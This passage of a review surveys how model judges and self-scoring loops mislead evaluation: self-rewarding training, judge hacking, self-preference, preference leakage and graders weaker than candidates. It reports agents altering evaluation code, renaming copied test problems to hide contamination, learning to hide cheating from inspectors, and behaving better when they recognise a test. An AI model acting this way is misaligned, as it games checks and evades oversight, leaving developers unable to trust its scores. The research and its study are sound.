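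The remaining defence is to check how a gain arose. Zhang and colleagues kept every version of their agents, so a person can trace a suspicious score to the edit that produced it. In PostTrainBench, the judge model checked each run's code and data for rule-breaking. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss contamination or wrongly report it. In one case, an agent renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. In another, the training set came from a public collection that contained problems derived from the test.

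A list of prohibited shortcuts is also incomplete. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, notes that several PostTrainBench rules are so specific that they look like fixes added after early trials. Rank and colleagues do report that in earlier versions one agent altered the evaluation code and another submitted a ready-trained model, and that they then changed the instructions and added the judge model.

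Inspection becomes less reliable if its results feed back into training. A model penalised whenever an inspector notices cheating can learn either to stop cheating or to hide it, and either change raises the score the inspector gives. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training might teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might only have learned to evade detection. METR says that a test before release can't rule this out.

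## A model scoring its own work without an answer key

In the over-optimization experiments, one model wrote the answers and a separate reward model scored them, but a single model can do both. This is appealing when there is no answer key, because the model can score any number of its own answers without waiting for people to mark them.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced this kind of training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers to requests and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. Then they ran this loop:

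1. A fixed model writes new requests that resemble the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the pair if their scores are equal.
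5. Training makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other one.
6. The new model goes back to the first step.

After one round, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer for 55.5% of 256 test requests and the old model's for 11.7%, with the rest tied. After another round, the split was 47.7% to 12.5%. The model's scores also agreed more closely with human rankings than before.

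The loop relied partly on outside judgments. Yuan and colleagues kept only the scoring examples that agreed with human rankings, and they used Claude 2, another company's model, to decide when to stop each training run. The win rate did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, where an answer is either right or wrong. They conclude that the training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge.

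*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in mathematics, measured against correct answers. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, while a fixed copy of the same model marked each answer right or wrong. They tried four prompts for this judge. With the most explicit prompt, performance rose by about 20%, roughly as much as with an exact checker. With the other three, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its actual performance suffered. The researchers could tell which prompt worked only because they could check the answers exactly.

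The researchers also had the model write its own practice problems in integration (a branch of calculus) and mark its own solutions. It then scored 43% on the qualifying exam for a student contest at MIT, which they report as an 8% improvement over the original model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point difference equals a fifth of a problem.

### Why a model might learn from its own verdicts

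The argument for self-rewarding training has four steps:

1. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one.
2. A model can therefore often tell its right answers from its wrong ones.
3. So the answers it accepts are right more often than its answers in general.
4. Training on the accepted answers makes answers like them more common, and the model improves.

Integration fits the argument well. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but anyone can check a proposed one by differentiating it, which is routine.

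Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the third step into a quantity that researchers can measure, the generation-verification gap. When the judge simply accepts or rejects,

gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and as a judge it accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 22 points over the original 60%. If it instead accepts 85% of the wrong ones, 34 wrong answers get through, only 61% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is about 1 point. Testing the judge only on right answers would show no difference between the two cases.

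The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds for any answer × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted).

The model in the example starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, that an answer is right. Acceptance by the first judge multiplies those odds by 3, and acceptance by the second multiplies them by only 1.06. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often multiplies the odds by 1, however strict it is, so its verdicts don't help pick out the right answers.

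Selection can add information when checking involves work that the model didn't do while answering, such as differentiating the result. But it can't supply a fact that the model lacks, and it needs different answers to choose from. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, no judge can pick out a right one. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) notes that self-training by filtering has this limitation whenever a model is nearly certain of a mistaken belief.

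### Where checking is easier

Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of mathematics problems, with 128 answers to each question. For the weakest models, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every checking method, even though these models solved some of the problems. Checking evidently requires some minimum ability too. Medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they explained their reasoning before giving a score. When they only labelled an answer "correct" or "incorrect", even some models with 14 or 32 billion parameters had no positive gap.

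Most models did not improve on tasks that require retrieving information. A likely reason is that checking a date from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so checking isn't easier. Most also failed to improve on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities.

Even where the gap exists, training eliminates it. When Song and colleagues repeated the process, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, as quickly in large models as in small ones, and the answers became less varied.

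The argument is hard to test on open-ended writing because there is no answer key. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reports that base models could already largely predict how an outside judge model would score their answers to open-ended requests, and that training on 160 examples improved the predictions. However, every evaluator in the study was a language model, so the result shows only that models agree with each other, possibly because they share the same preferences.

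### When the judge accepts more and the answers stay the same

A positive gap at the start doesn't guarantee that training will help. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, with the correct answers hidden from both the model and the judge. After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers, up from 71.6%, but the share of answers that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A loop that relied on the judge would have recorded a gain of 22 points when the true gain was about zero.

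Zhou's figures imply that before training, about 28% of the answers the judge accepted were right, compared with 21% of all answers. The judge was therefore slightly informative, but nearly three-quarters of the answers it accepted were wrong, so training mostly rewarded wrong answers that looked right. After training, about 21% of accepted answers and 20% of all answers were right, so the judge was almost useless.

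The new wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and no more polished. Their working was tidy, but their arithmetic was faulty.

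Zhou made this failure more likely by telling the model to answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which happens when it accepts every answer. When Zhou let the model reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and after training the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points. Self-scoring is therefore most misleading on tasks that a model usually fails, which are also the tasks where people most want it to improve.

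The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than the inflated verdicts, because rewarding the model for truly correct answers raised its accuracy by only 3 points in the same set-up. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) shows lost learning more clearly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 points when its rewards were based on the correct answers, but did not improve when they came from judge models. One of those judges, a separate model with 7 billion parameters, accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

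Similar inflation occurs without training, even when the model is allowed to reason. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them. For a single program, its acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. When it chose the best of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

The failure doesn't always happen. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the verdicts became inflated in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two.

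### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful helped little, as it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. But when Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the other answer still in view, it accepted only 1.2%. Seeing an answer apparently makes the judge more likely to accept it, unless the judge has already written down a different one.

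If the judge solves each problem independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets the problems wrong, which was 7% of the time here. If a judge does accept wrong answers more often than that error rate, the answers it was shown must have influenced its verdicts.

The remedy of having the judge answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare exactly. In the programming experiment, answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 points but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's own programs were wrong.

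Zhou's mathematics judge also had an unusual advantage because it could solve 93% of the problems, while the model that wrote the answers was not allowed to reason and solved about 20%. A model that already reasons when it answers has much less to gain from solving the same problem again when it judges. Training with the improved judge kept the verdicts reliable, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

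### Majority votes and confidence

Some methods use no written verdict and reward the model for consistency or confidence, whether or not its answer is right. *Co-RL* (2026) describes three of them. In TTRL, the model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Intuitor rewards the model when its next-token probabilities are far from equal, meaning that it strongly favours some tokens. RENT rewards low entropy, which is another measure of confidence.

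Training a model on its own majority answers can still raise its accuracy. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 45% of the time, with its mistakes scattered over many different answers. It answers a second question correctly 30% of the time, but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Enough training on the majority answers would bring the first question close to 100% and the second close to zero, so average accuracy would rise from 37.5% to about 50%. The trained model gives in one attempt the answer that the original model would have reached by voting, so its accuracy is limited to the share of questions on which the original model's most common answer was right.

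Confidence rewards have a similar effect. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses one version, in which an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. In the simplest case, each round of training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. This helps if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, the right answer's probability falls from 40% to 4%.

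Researchers call this sharpening. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* cites work by He and others which found that rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial distribution of answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that part of the reported improvement from confidence and entropy rewards may come from contamination. A model that saw the test problems in its original training may be most confident about the answers it memorised, and sharpening would make it give those answers more often.

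The gains don't last under prolonged training, which *Co-RL* reports made TTRL degenerate and then collapse. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a model that gave the same answer to every question would win every vote. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that most reward errors in methods like these come from rewarding wrong answers, and that this does more damage than failing to reward right ones. Rewarding a wrong answer makes it more common and so more likely to win the next vote.

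As in the over-optimization experiments, the reward doesn't show when to stop training. In 33 of the 42 runs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which used judge models instead of votes, accuracy on the training questions peaked only after the model had begun to exploit the judge. Stopping those runs at the first sign of exploitation would have lost some of the improvement.

### Tests written by the system they test

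Programmers usually check code by running tests, but this check can be less objective when the same model writes both the code and the tests. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* cites a finding that tests written after the code caught 14% of its faults, while independently written tests caught 25%. A model that has just written faulty code tends to write the faulty result into its tests as the correct answer.

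In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had each agent write a program to play an Atari video game and the tests that scored the program from 0 to 1, and let it revise both over ten rounds. The researchers also ran the programs in the real game, without showing the agents the results. In Pong, the programs of six of the seven models finished with −21, the lowest possible score and slightly worse than random play. The agents' own tests gave these six programs between 0.83 and 1.00, with the 1.00 going to GPT-5.5's program.

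This could happen without any agent cheating. For instance, an agent that underestimates the ball's speed could write a program for slow balls and then test it with slow balls. In Breakout, another of the games, a rule that tests could only become stricter did not reliably help, because stricter tests can contain the same mistake.

Guo and colleagues also prove that better use of the agent's own evidence can't always solve the problem. For any rule that relies only on what the agent can see,

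chance of rejecting a good change + chance of accepting a bad one ≥ 1 − D.

Anything the agent might observe can be more likely after a good change than after a bad one, or less likely, and D is the largest such difference in probability. If D is 0.1, the rate of accepting bad changes and the rate of rejecting good ones add up to at least 90%, compared with 100% for a coin toss. Getting the total below 90% requires evidence from another source.

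Their remedy, SEAL, keeps the agent's tests but adds a hidden trial in the real game. If the new program does clearly worse there than the current one, the system restores the current program and its tests. The agent learns only whether its change passed. In Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score of all six models tested, with GPT-5.5's rising from 7.4 to 15.2. Each average covers only three runs, and for some models those runs varied widely. It is also unclear how much the secrecy contributed. When agents could see the trial's scores, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average stayed the same, while GPT-5.5's fell to 8.3.

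A model that writes poor tests may be able to write better ones. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five kinds of task, along with checks meant to raise an alarm when something went wrong. The programs scored well, but after the researchers changed the environment, the checks missed half or more of the resulting failures in four of the five kinds of task. Once called back, the agents could usually repair the program. When the strongest agent was told that only its checks would call it back, it wrote checks that caught most failures.

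### Judging research

An open research question has no answer key, no majority answer and no set of tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied this case using "shadow evaluations". They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question concerned the personas of language models, and the other how to detect that a model for tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing for experiments.

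The agents did all the engineering without help, and the graders found their first ideas reasonable. But both agents settled on a direction early. The first had planned to explore for at least 36 hours but stopped after five. The second used small tests to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither looked for a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside review programs. The human graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

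Self-rewarding training needs some answers that are better than others, so that a judge can choose between them. These agents kept revising one weak paper, so the reviewer had nothing good to select. The reviewer's verdict also didn't make clear what the agents should do next. It listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important.

Kirgis and colleagues see the reviews as a sign that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The reviewer in their study judged two bad papers, so testing whether it can tell good papers from bad would require giving it good papers too.

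The instructions may also have contributed to the failure, since they required a paper and did not let the agents report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same problems. That agent stopped because it ran out of money, not ideas. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it had begun to test any solution on a larger scale.

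## A model grading its successor

A model can help to produce its successor by writing training data, choosing changes to the training or judging the successor's answers. If it then grades the successor, it is judging another model's answers, but its verdict can still be wrong for three reasons. The grader is related to the successor and may favour it. The grader may also be less capable than the successor, and so unable to tell which of the successor's answers are right. Finally, the successor may behave differently during a test, so that even a perfect grader would be judging behaviour that users never see.

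### How far judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found it in leading models of the time. The models could also tell their own text from other text with better-than-chance accuracy. Fine-tuning models to be better or worse at this raised or lowered their self-preference in proportion, which suggests that models favour text because they recognise it as their own.

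A judge's preference for its own answers is sometimes deserved, since a strong model often does write the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, to separate the cases where a judge rightly chose its own answer from those where it chose its own answer even though that answer was wrong.

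Even a vote for its own wrong answer doesn't prove that the judge favours itself. A model that got a question wrong is probably a poor judge of that question, and might have picked a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeating the comparison. They define

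self-preference = chance of voting for its own wrong answer − chance of voting for another model's wrong answer.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference survived this subtraction. (The paper's abstract attaches the remaining 89.6% to a different quantity, but its introduction and conclusion both support this reading.)

The average hides large differences between judges. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

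| Judge's parameters | Questions it got wrong | Average chance of voting for its own wrong answer | Self-preference after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

On these questions, the larger judges had more real self-preference, although they made fewer mistakes for it to affect. But the 32-billion-parameter model had almost none on programming problems. When GPT-4 judged the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, it was about 20 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. GPT-5, rather than people, supplied the reference verdicts on those summaries.

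A judge that accepts wrong answers from any model will cause false promotions whether or not it favours itself, so the errors that the subtraction removes can still do harm. The subtraction matters for choosing a remedy, because switching to an unrelated judge of the same ability would remove only the real self-preference.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that has learned to write like it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests. They trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these copies against each other.

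The leakage score compares two judges, each of which is the teacher of one student. For each student, it measures how far the win rate given by its own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers of a Mistral 7B model, the score was 23.6%.

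The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Writer of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for successors. In that test, the judge's answers trained one model, whose own answers then trained the student. The bias hardly weakened over the extra generation, so a line of successors could keep a style that the original grader favors without getting any better.

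Leakage isn't inevitable. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, though two judges with the same bias would also produce a score of zero. The score also fell, to 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them. A training loop may therefore have less leakage if it uses a model to pick its data rather than write it.

Hiding who wrote an answer wouldn't solve the problem, because the judges already identified their own students' answers only about as well as chance. The answers did contain traces of the teachers, since a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style accounted for about half of the effect in that pair. The bias was generally stronger on subjective questions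 than in mathematics.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which can limit the benefit of using a grader from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using another company's grader may therefore become less useful as models improve.

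A judge's similarity to the model it grades affects the grades. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%. But when Qwen2.5 72B judged their written answers, it marked 67% of Llama's correct and 71% of the smaller Qwen's, so a loop that used this judge would have promoted the worse model.

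That pair belongs to one family, but the effect extended to any models that tended to make the same mistakes. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on each of 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select its answer. Weaker models must account for some of the shortfall, but if the models' mistakes had been independent, they would have spread over different options and mostly lost the vote.

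### An audit that shares the judge's bias

Even an audit on unused tasks can confirm a gain that doesn't exist if a related judge grades it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who calculated the effect of luck on a loop in which nothing improves, also derived the size of this error:

audited gain − true gain = shared fraction × rise in the development judge's bias.

The development judge is the one whose scores guided the loop, and its bias is the amount by which it systematically overrates a system. The shared fraction is the part of that bias that the audit's grader also has. It is 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way, and 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to the judge's. The equation describes averages and assumes that the audit's other errors cancel out.

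Suppose a loop truly improves a model by 1 point, while the judge's bias in the model's favour rises by 4 points. The development score then goes up by 5. If the audit's grader shares three-quarters of the bias, the audit reports a gain of 4 points, 3 of which are false. Someone comparing the two figures would think the audit had confirmed most of the improvement, when 4 of the 5 points in the development score came from bias.

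Zhou's experiment with self-graded mathematics gives a rough idea of how large the shared fraction can be. Judges that weren't involved in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it. Since accuracy barely changed, comparing their increases with the increase for the model's own judge gives shared fractions of about 77% for Qwen3-14B, 62% for Gemma-3-12B and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using another company's model as the judge reduced the false gain, but by well under half in Gemma's case.

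The error can also build up over many promotions. If each one raises the bias by at least half a point, then after ten promotions an audit with a shared fraction of three-quarters will overstate the gain by at least 3.75 points on average.

The shared fraction can be calculated for Zhou's experiment only because the mathematics problems had known answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that estimating it always requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that checks the claimed property, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled examples. No program can check a task such as essay writing, so the reference has to come from experts or labelled examples.

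### Grading a more capable model

An unrelated grader can still fail because it is less accurate than the candidate. Suppose it grades 100 yes-or-no questions by answering them itself and marking the candidate right wherever the two agree. The grader gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. B is better, but it scores 85 because it disagrees with the grader on 15 questions, while A disagrees on 5 and scores 95.

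*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when every candidate correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Real models don't fit that condition exactly. When Llama 3 70B's answers were used to grade the ten best models on MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. Kim and colleagues also found that judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.

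One remedy is to measure the judge's error on a small sample with true labels and correct for it:

estimated score = judge's average score on many answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labelled sample.

This removes the bias on average. But the correction comes from the small sample, so it has its own chance error, which more verdicts from the judge can't reduce. How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its marks and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best version of this method needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as evaluation without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better when each answer and each verdict is simply right or wrong, the labelled sample is random and the method uses only the marks.

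Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the candidate's answers. The judge then saves at most half of the labels, however many answers it grades.

A good candidate makes few mistakes, and a judge no more accurate than the candidate makes at least as many. Suppose the candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gets 90 of its 100 verdicts right. If the judge catches five of the ten bad answers and marks five good ones wrong, ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones, is about 0.20, and a job that needed 1,000 labels still needs about 800. The judge is more useful if all ten of its mistakes are good answers marked wrong, because it then catches every bad answer. In that case ρ² is 0.44 and the job needs about 560 labels.

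In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the saving was more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, describes a similar limit. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted many bad answers, and the study concludes that large numbers of such verdicts can't replace even a modest amount of human labelling.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, it could save up to three-quarters of the labels. This matches the argument for self-rewarding training, which also works best where checking is easy.

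Promotion decisions often compare two similar models' answers to the same request, so each model wins about half the time. If a judge is right 85% of the time, its accuracy is higher than this 50% "score", so the theorem doesn't apply, although the formula does. If the judge's mistakes favour each model equally often, ρ is 0.7 and ρ² is 0.49, so the judge still saves only about half of the labels. At 90% accuracy, it would save 64%.

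### Training a stronger model with a weaker one

The results on weak-to-strong training look more hopeful. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models were more accurate than their supervisors. A strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and even imperfect labels can show it which task to do. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern, the strong model also can't learn a wrong rule from them.

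Goel and colleagues repeated this kind of training with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. The student gained more when it differed more from its supervisor, which they attribute to the two models knowing different things. They also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they get more capable. If that continues, a model may have less to teach a close successor than an unrelated model of the same ability would.

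This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' limit, because training a better model and showing that it is better are separate problems. Suppose a supervisor is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and its student is right on 88. Measured against the supervisor's labels, the student can score at most 92, while a student that copied every label, mistakes included, would score 100. Researchers have the correct answers, so they know that weak-to-strong training works. A training loop with only the weaker model's verdicts might produce a better successor and then reject it.

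### Candidates that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run, measured by how often the model mentioned a test in its written reasoning. This measure would miss cases where the model recognised a test but didn't mention it.

Recognising a test makes a model's score misleading only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate is 8%. If its successor recognises 60% of them, the measured rate falls to 4%. The successor looks twice as safe, although it behaves the same as the old model in ordinary use.

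If a successor behaves differently when it recognises a test, changing the grader wouldn't correct the problem, because the grader may already be judging each test answer correctly. Labelled examples from the same tests wouldn't reveal the problem either. A separate check for test awareness, like the one in the larger trials of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, can miss recognition that the model doesn't show. Also grading a sample of ordinary use would be a more direct check, though the sample may not include rare failures.

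### Why developers use model graders anyway

Human grading is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge", notes that simple scoring programs don't work for open-ended questions. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that human graders disagree with one another, which makes results hard to reproduce when evaluation has to run continuously. A fixed judge model can apply the same prompt to every answer from the candidate and the incumbent, while the group of human graders may change between evaluations.

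Human graders also make mistakes, and Dorner and colleagues' limit applies equally to poorly instructed crowdworkers. But people are sometimes much more reliable than models. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used a language model to help classify research papers, and had a person independently classify 30 of them. The model and the person disagreed on 177 of 900 items. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from the model, sided with the person on 174 of the 177.

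Developers can combine the two by having people label some answers and using these to calibrate the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this with two rates, the share of right answers that the judge accepts (T) and the share of wrong ones that it accepts (F). Then

share of answers accepted = F + (T − F) × true success rate.

Suppose labels on the incumbent's answers show that T is 90% and F is 30%. If the judge accepts 66% of the incumbent's answers and 72% of the successor's, the formula gives true success rates of 60% and 70%. The real gain would be 10 points rather than the measured 6, because the judge's mistakes reduced the measured difference.

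This correction assumes that the judge treats both models' answers alike. If the successor's wrong answers are more convincing and the judge accepts 45% of them, the same 72% corresponds to a true success rate of 60%, which is no gain. Developers therefore have to label the successor's own answers, and do so again for each later successor.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether language models had correctly combined conflicting edits to a program. The study first tested the judge on 292 human-labelled results from existing software tools. The judge accepted none of the bad results and 64.6% of the good ones, so the study treats its scores for language models as lower bounds. That holds only if the judge is equally strict with language models' mistakes. In one group of 20 results from a separate sample, a second version of the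 judge accepted two of the four bad ones. Four bad results are too few to measure the false acceptance rate, but the two errors show that it can't be assumed to be zero.

A judge's accuracy can also vary by subject. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that this variation can bias evaluation, and offers a version of its correction that allows for it. For example, if a judge is reliable on mathematics but lenient on law, its average error rate would be wrong for a successor that had changed mainly in law.

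The labels used to test a judge may also come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of program code on 54 cases. People scored 15 of them, and a model tuned to match those people labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of the agreement it reports is therefore between a judge and another model. Every judge in the study also came from one model family.

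Even so, calibration can reduce the bias towards related models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled comparisons involving models trained on its outputs. They measured how much more often it wrongly chose the related model than wrongly rejected it. Calibrating the scores with a separate set of examples cut this difference from 17.8 points to 7.3, while asking GPT-4 to reason first cut it only to 15.6. Changing the prompt didn't help, and neither did paraphrasing the answers, although rewriting them had reduced the bias in the earlier experiment.

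### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research in August, up from under 1% in February. According to the Los Angeles Times, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt. Anthropic says it used its own models to make these ratings.

The February figure is somewhat reassuring. If the rater had wrongly given Claude the lead in 10% of the tasks led by people, that figure would have been about 10% or higher, so the rater's rate of such mistakes must have been under about 1% then. If neither the rater nor the kind of evidence it read changed afterwards, most of the rise is probably real.

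But the work it rated did change. By August Claude was doing more of the research and may have written more of the records that the ratings depend on. A newer model's records might describe its part more fully, or in a style that makes a related rater more likely to credit it. The share of tasks wrongly credited to Claude, among those it didn't lead, could then have risen along with the true share of tasks it led. If that error rate had reached 10%, and the rater recognised 90% of the tasks that Claude did lead, the true figure for August would be 20% instead of 26%.

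People could check this by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the model's ratings. With 200 tasks from August, the standard error on a share of 26% would be about 3 points. That would be precise enough to confirm a large rise since February, but not to distinguish 20% from 26% with much confidence.

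## Does the evaluator set a ceiling on improvement?

A grader that can't recognise a better successor may also stop a loop from improving any further. The argument for such a ceiling has four steps:

1. The loop keeps a change only if it raises the evaluator's score.
2. Above some level of ability, the evaluator gives every candidate about the same score.
3. The loop has no other information about which candidate is better.
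4. So improvement stops at about that level.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that hit this kind of ceiling. An agent wrote research papers, and a fixed language-model reviewer decided which to accept. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers that counted towards the agent's score, so no later change could raise that score.

### Objections to the ceiling argument

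Not every loop follows the first step. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept agents that scored lower than their parents, and some later systems choose which agent to build on by how well its descendants score. But these systems still use scores to decide where to search, so their search has no guidance when all the scores are the same.

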